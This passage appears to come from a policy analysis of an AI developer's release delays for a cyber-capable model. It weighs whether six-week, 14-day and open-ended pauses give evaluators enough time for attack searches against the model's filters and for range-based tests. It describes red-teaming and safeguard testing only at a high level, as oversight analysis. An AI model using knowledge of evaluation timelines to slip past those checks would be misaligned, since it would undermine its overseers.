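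The six-week training delay gives testers only a little more time. It is less than a third of the five months AISI took to build Zero Energy. In the queue example, reviewers could check 240 reports in six weeks, but existing models would keep producing new ones, so the queue would still grow. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December 2026 that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. An effect that small is plausible because Anthropic is continuing other research and its competitors haven't stopped theirs.

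The 14-day wait is long enough for some useful tests. An attack search like those in *Claudini*, or a typical run on Zero Energy, can finish within two days, which would leave people more than a week to check the results. But two weeks is too short to run a threat-led test or build a new range, so evaluators would need to prepare most of their tests in advance.

The pause on general release could matter more, because it depends on a result and has no end date. Most current schedules require testers to finish in time for a release, but this release has to wait until the filters are good enough. How strict that condition is depends on what counts as good enough. Anthropic could make it more convincing by stating the required result in advance and letting an embedded assessor check it with a new search for attacks.

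Such a pause also leaves defenders without a better tool for searching their own code, while other developers may release models of similar ability. Leading open-weight models are also only months behind on cyber tasks. A pause by one company therefore gives defenders limited time, which helps them only if they use it to fix flaws they already know about.
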